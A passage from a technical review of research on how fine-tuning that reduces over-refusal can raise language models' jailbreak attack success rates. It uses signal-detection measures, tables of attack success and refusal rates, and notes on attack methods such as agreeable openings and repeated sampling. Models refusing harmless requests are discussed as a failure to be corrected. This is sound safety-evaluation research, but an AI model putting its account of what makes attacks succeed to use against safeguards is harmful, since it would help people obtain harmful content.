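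Newer evidence suggests that training models to answer harmless requests they tend to refuse can also make them more likely to help with harmful ones. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Llama 3 models and Qwen3-4B. A judge model then scored their answers to plain harmful requests from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The models averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data, and between 2.08 and 2.82 after training on harmless requests they had tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. Training on explicitly harmful data gave averages of 4.59 to 4.74.

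The damage grew with the strength of the original refusals. In four matched datasets with the same target answers, Llama-3.1-8B had initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts, and its harm scores after training were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. But strong initial refusals did not always lead to severe damage. The model had initially refused more than 90% of the prompts in each of a pair of datasets, yet harmful requests succeeded 69% of the time after training on one and 5% after training on the other. In the second dataset, a superficial feature of the prompts let the model learn a narrow exception instead of a general habit of answering.

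This raises a concern about look-alike training, which also rewards a model for answering what it used to refuse, but Wang and colleagues' data, unlike look-alike training data, contained no harmful prompts with refusals. Under the refusal rule, *p* was 0 for every feature in their training set, so nothing rewarded the model for continuing to refuse. Training only on attacks has the opposite problem, because nothing rewards the model for answering.

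Gupta and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on ordinary harmless prompts raised its attack success rate (ASR) on ClearHarm from 1.1% to 8.1%. The same training raised the 3B model's ASR from 8.0% to 16.6%, although its ASR on WildJailbreak fell. When the training set instead alternated attacks with harmless look-alikes, the ASR on ClearHarm stayed between 0% and 1.7% on both models. All of these tests used fixed prompts, so they do not measure robustness to an attacker that adapts. Still, a developer who wants to undo over-refusal after safety training should probably include harmful prompts with refusals in the same fine-tuning run.

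### Three causes that look alike

When a change lowers over-refusal and raises the ASR, there are at least three possible explanations:

- The refusal threshold has moved. The defender sorts prompts as well as before, but it now answers some that it considers riskier.
- Some training prompts had the wrong label. The defender learned to answer requests that were really harmful, because the data called them harmless.
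- The objectives compete. The defender follows instructions more readily, so attacks that exploit instruction-following work better, even though it judges ordinary requests just as well.

A developer can move a threshold back, correct the labels, or change the objective, but cannot tell from the two error rates alone which remedy is needed.

#### Separating the threshold from the ability to discriminate

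Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, borrow a method from signal detection theory. If *H* is the share of harmful prompts refused and *F* the share of harmless prompts refused, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher *d*′ means that the model separates the two kinds of prompt better. A lower *c* means that it refuses more of both.

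Thirteen models received system prompts with different priorities, such as answering directly or refusing harmful requests. The type of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in the refusal threshold, *c*, that other factors left unexplained. The equivalent figure was 8% for *d*′, which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Every model refused more readily under the refusal prompts, where *c* averaged 0.302, than under the answering prompts, where it averaged 0.553. At a *d*′ of 2.4, moving from the first average to the second lowers refusals of harmful prompts from about 82% to 74%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 7% to 4%. An instruction to help therefore mostly moves the threshold, though this experiment did not change any model's training or use adaptive attacks, and the three proprietary models had samples of only 28 to 30 requests.

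The same formula applies to the training experiments if *H* is the share of attacks that fail. The table shows Llama models from three teams, all tested on WildJailbreak's fixed jailbreak-style prompts. The teams used different judges, so the values are comparable only within a team.

| Team and training | ASR | Refusals of harmless prompts | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, original | 11.5% | 22.4% | 1.96 |
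| attacks only, hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.05 |
| the same attacks with look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 1.66 |
| random attacks with look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 1.94 |
| AdvGame, original | 58.6% | 1.2% | 2.04 |
| trained with GRPO | 1.5% | 54.4% | 2.06 |
| trained with DPO | 6.4% | 30.1% | 2.04 |
| trained with IPO | 6.3% | 21.2% | 2.33 |
| MAGIC, original | 65.9% | 0.8% | 2.00 |
| trained | 14.7% | 3.2% | 2.90 |

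AdvGame's DPO model looks more helpful and less safe than its GRPO model, but both have almost the same *d*′ as the original model. By this measure, both kinds of training only made Llama more cautious, by different amounts. MAGIC's Llama did learn to separate the prompts better, although the version in MAGIC's ablation reaches a *d*′ of only 2.29.

Training with look-alikes did more than relax the refusal threshold in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. If the model trained only on the hardest attacks had relaxed its threshold until it refused 49.0% of harmless prompts, its ASR would have been about 15% according to the formula. The model trained with look-alikes had an ASR of 5.1% at that refusal rate. By this measure, look-alikes improved safety, even though the raw ASR rose. But none of the fine-tuned models separated harmful from harmless prompts better than the original model did, so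 a stricter threshold on the original might have worked as well.

Self-RedTeam's supervised loss also looks less harmful when measured by *d*′. It raised the ASR on both Qwen2.5-14B and Llama, but *d*′ fell from 2.30 to 2.19 on Qwen and rose from 2.13 to 2.31 on Llama. The ASR increase on both models comes mostly from a shift in the refusal threshold.

These values are rough. AdvGame's original Llama refused only three of 250 harmless prompts, so its true *d*′ could be about half a point higher or lower. The formula also assumes that the model's internal harmfulness scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow two normal curves of equal width. A better test would measure each model at several refusal thresholds, for example by adjusting the probability at which a refusal marker takes effect, and then compare ASRs at the same over-refusal rate, such as 5%. If the difference in ASR disappears,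 it was caused by the models' different thresholds.

#### Separating wrong labels from competing objectives

If a gap in ASR remains at matched over-refusal rates, the next clue to its cause is which requests produce the new failures. Wrong labels should cause failures on particular topics, even for plainly worded requests, and these failures should shrink when the developer corrects the labels and retrains. The expert check of Neuwinger and colleagues' harmless prompts showed that label errors are common enough to matter.

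Competing objectives should produce failures across many topics, but mainly under attacks that exploit instruction-following. A good test would be to train the same model at several levels of pressure to help, then run Wei and colleagues' paired attacks, one with an agreeable opening and one with a neutral opening, against each version. Suppose the two attacks succeed 10% and 5% of the time at low pressure. If they succeed 30% and 6% of the time at high pressure, the agreeable opening has become more effective, as expected if the objectives compete. If both rates rise together, the cause lies elsewhere. None of the experiments described here ran this test.

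The comparison also needs a reliable judge and equal attack budgets. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored the same attacks in low-resource languages and got an attack success rate of 96.0% with keyword matching but 2.7% with a model judge. Wang and colleagues' results have a milder version of this problem. At the highest dose, 94% of their model's replies to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase, but the average harm score was only 2.47 out of 5.

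Nguyen and colleagues also found that repeated sampling can expose unsafe behaviour after an initial refusal. A small rise in the attack success rate per attempt can therefore help a persistent attacker a great deal. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, 20 attempts give a 33% chance of at least one success. At 5% per attempt, the chance is 64%.
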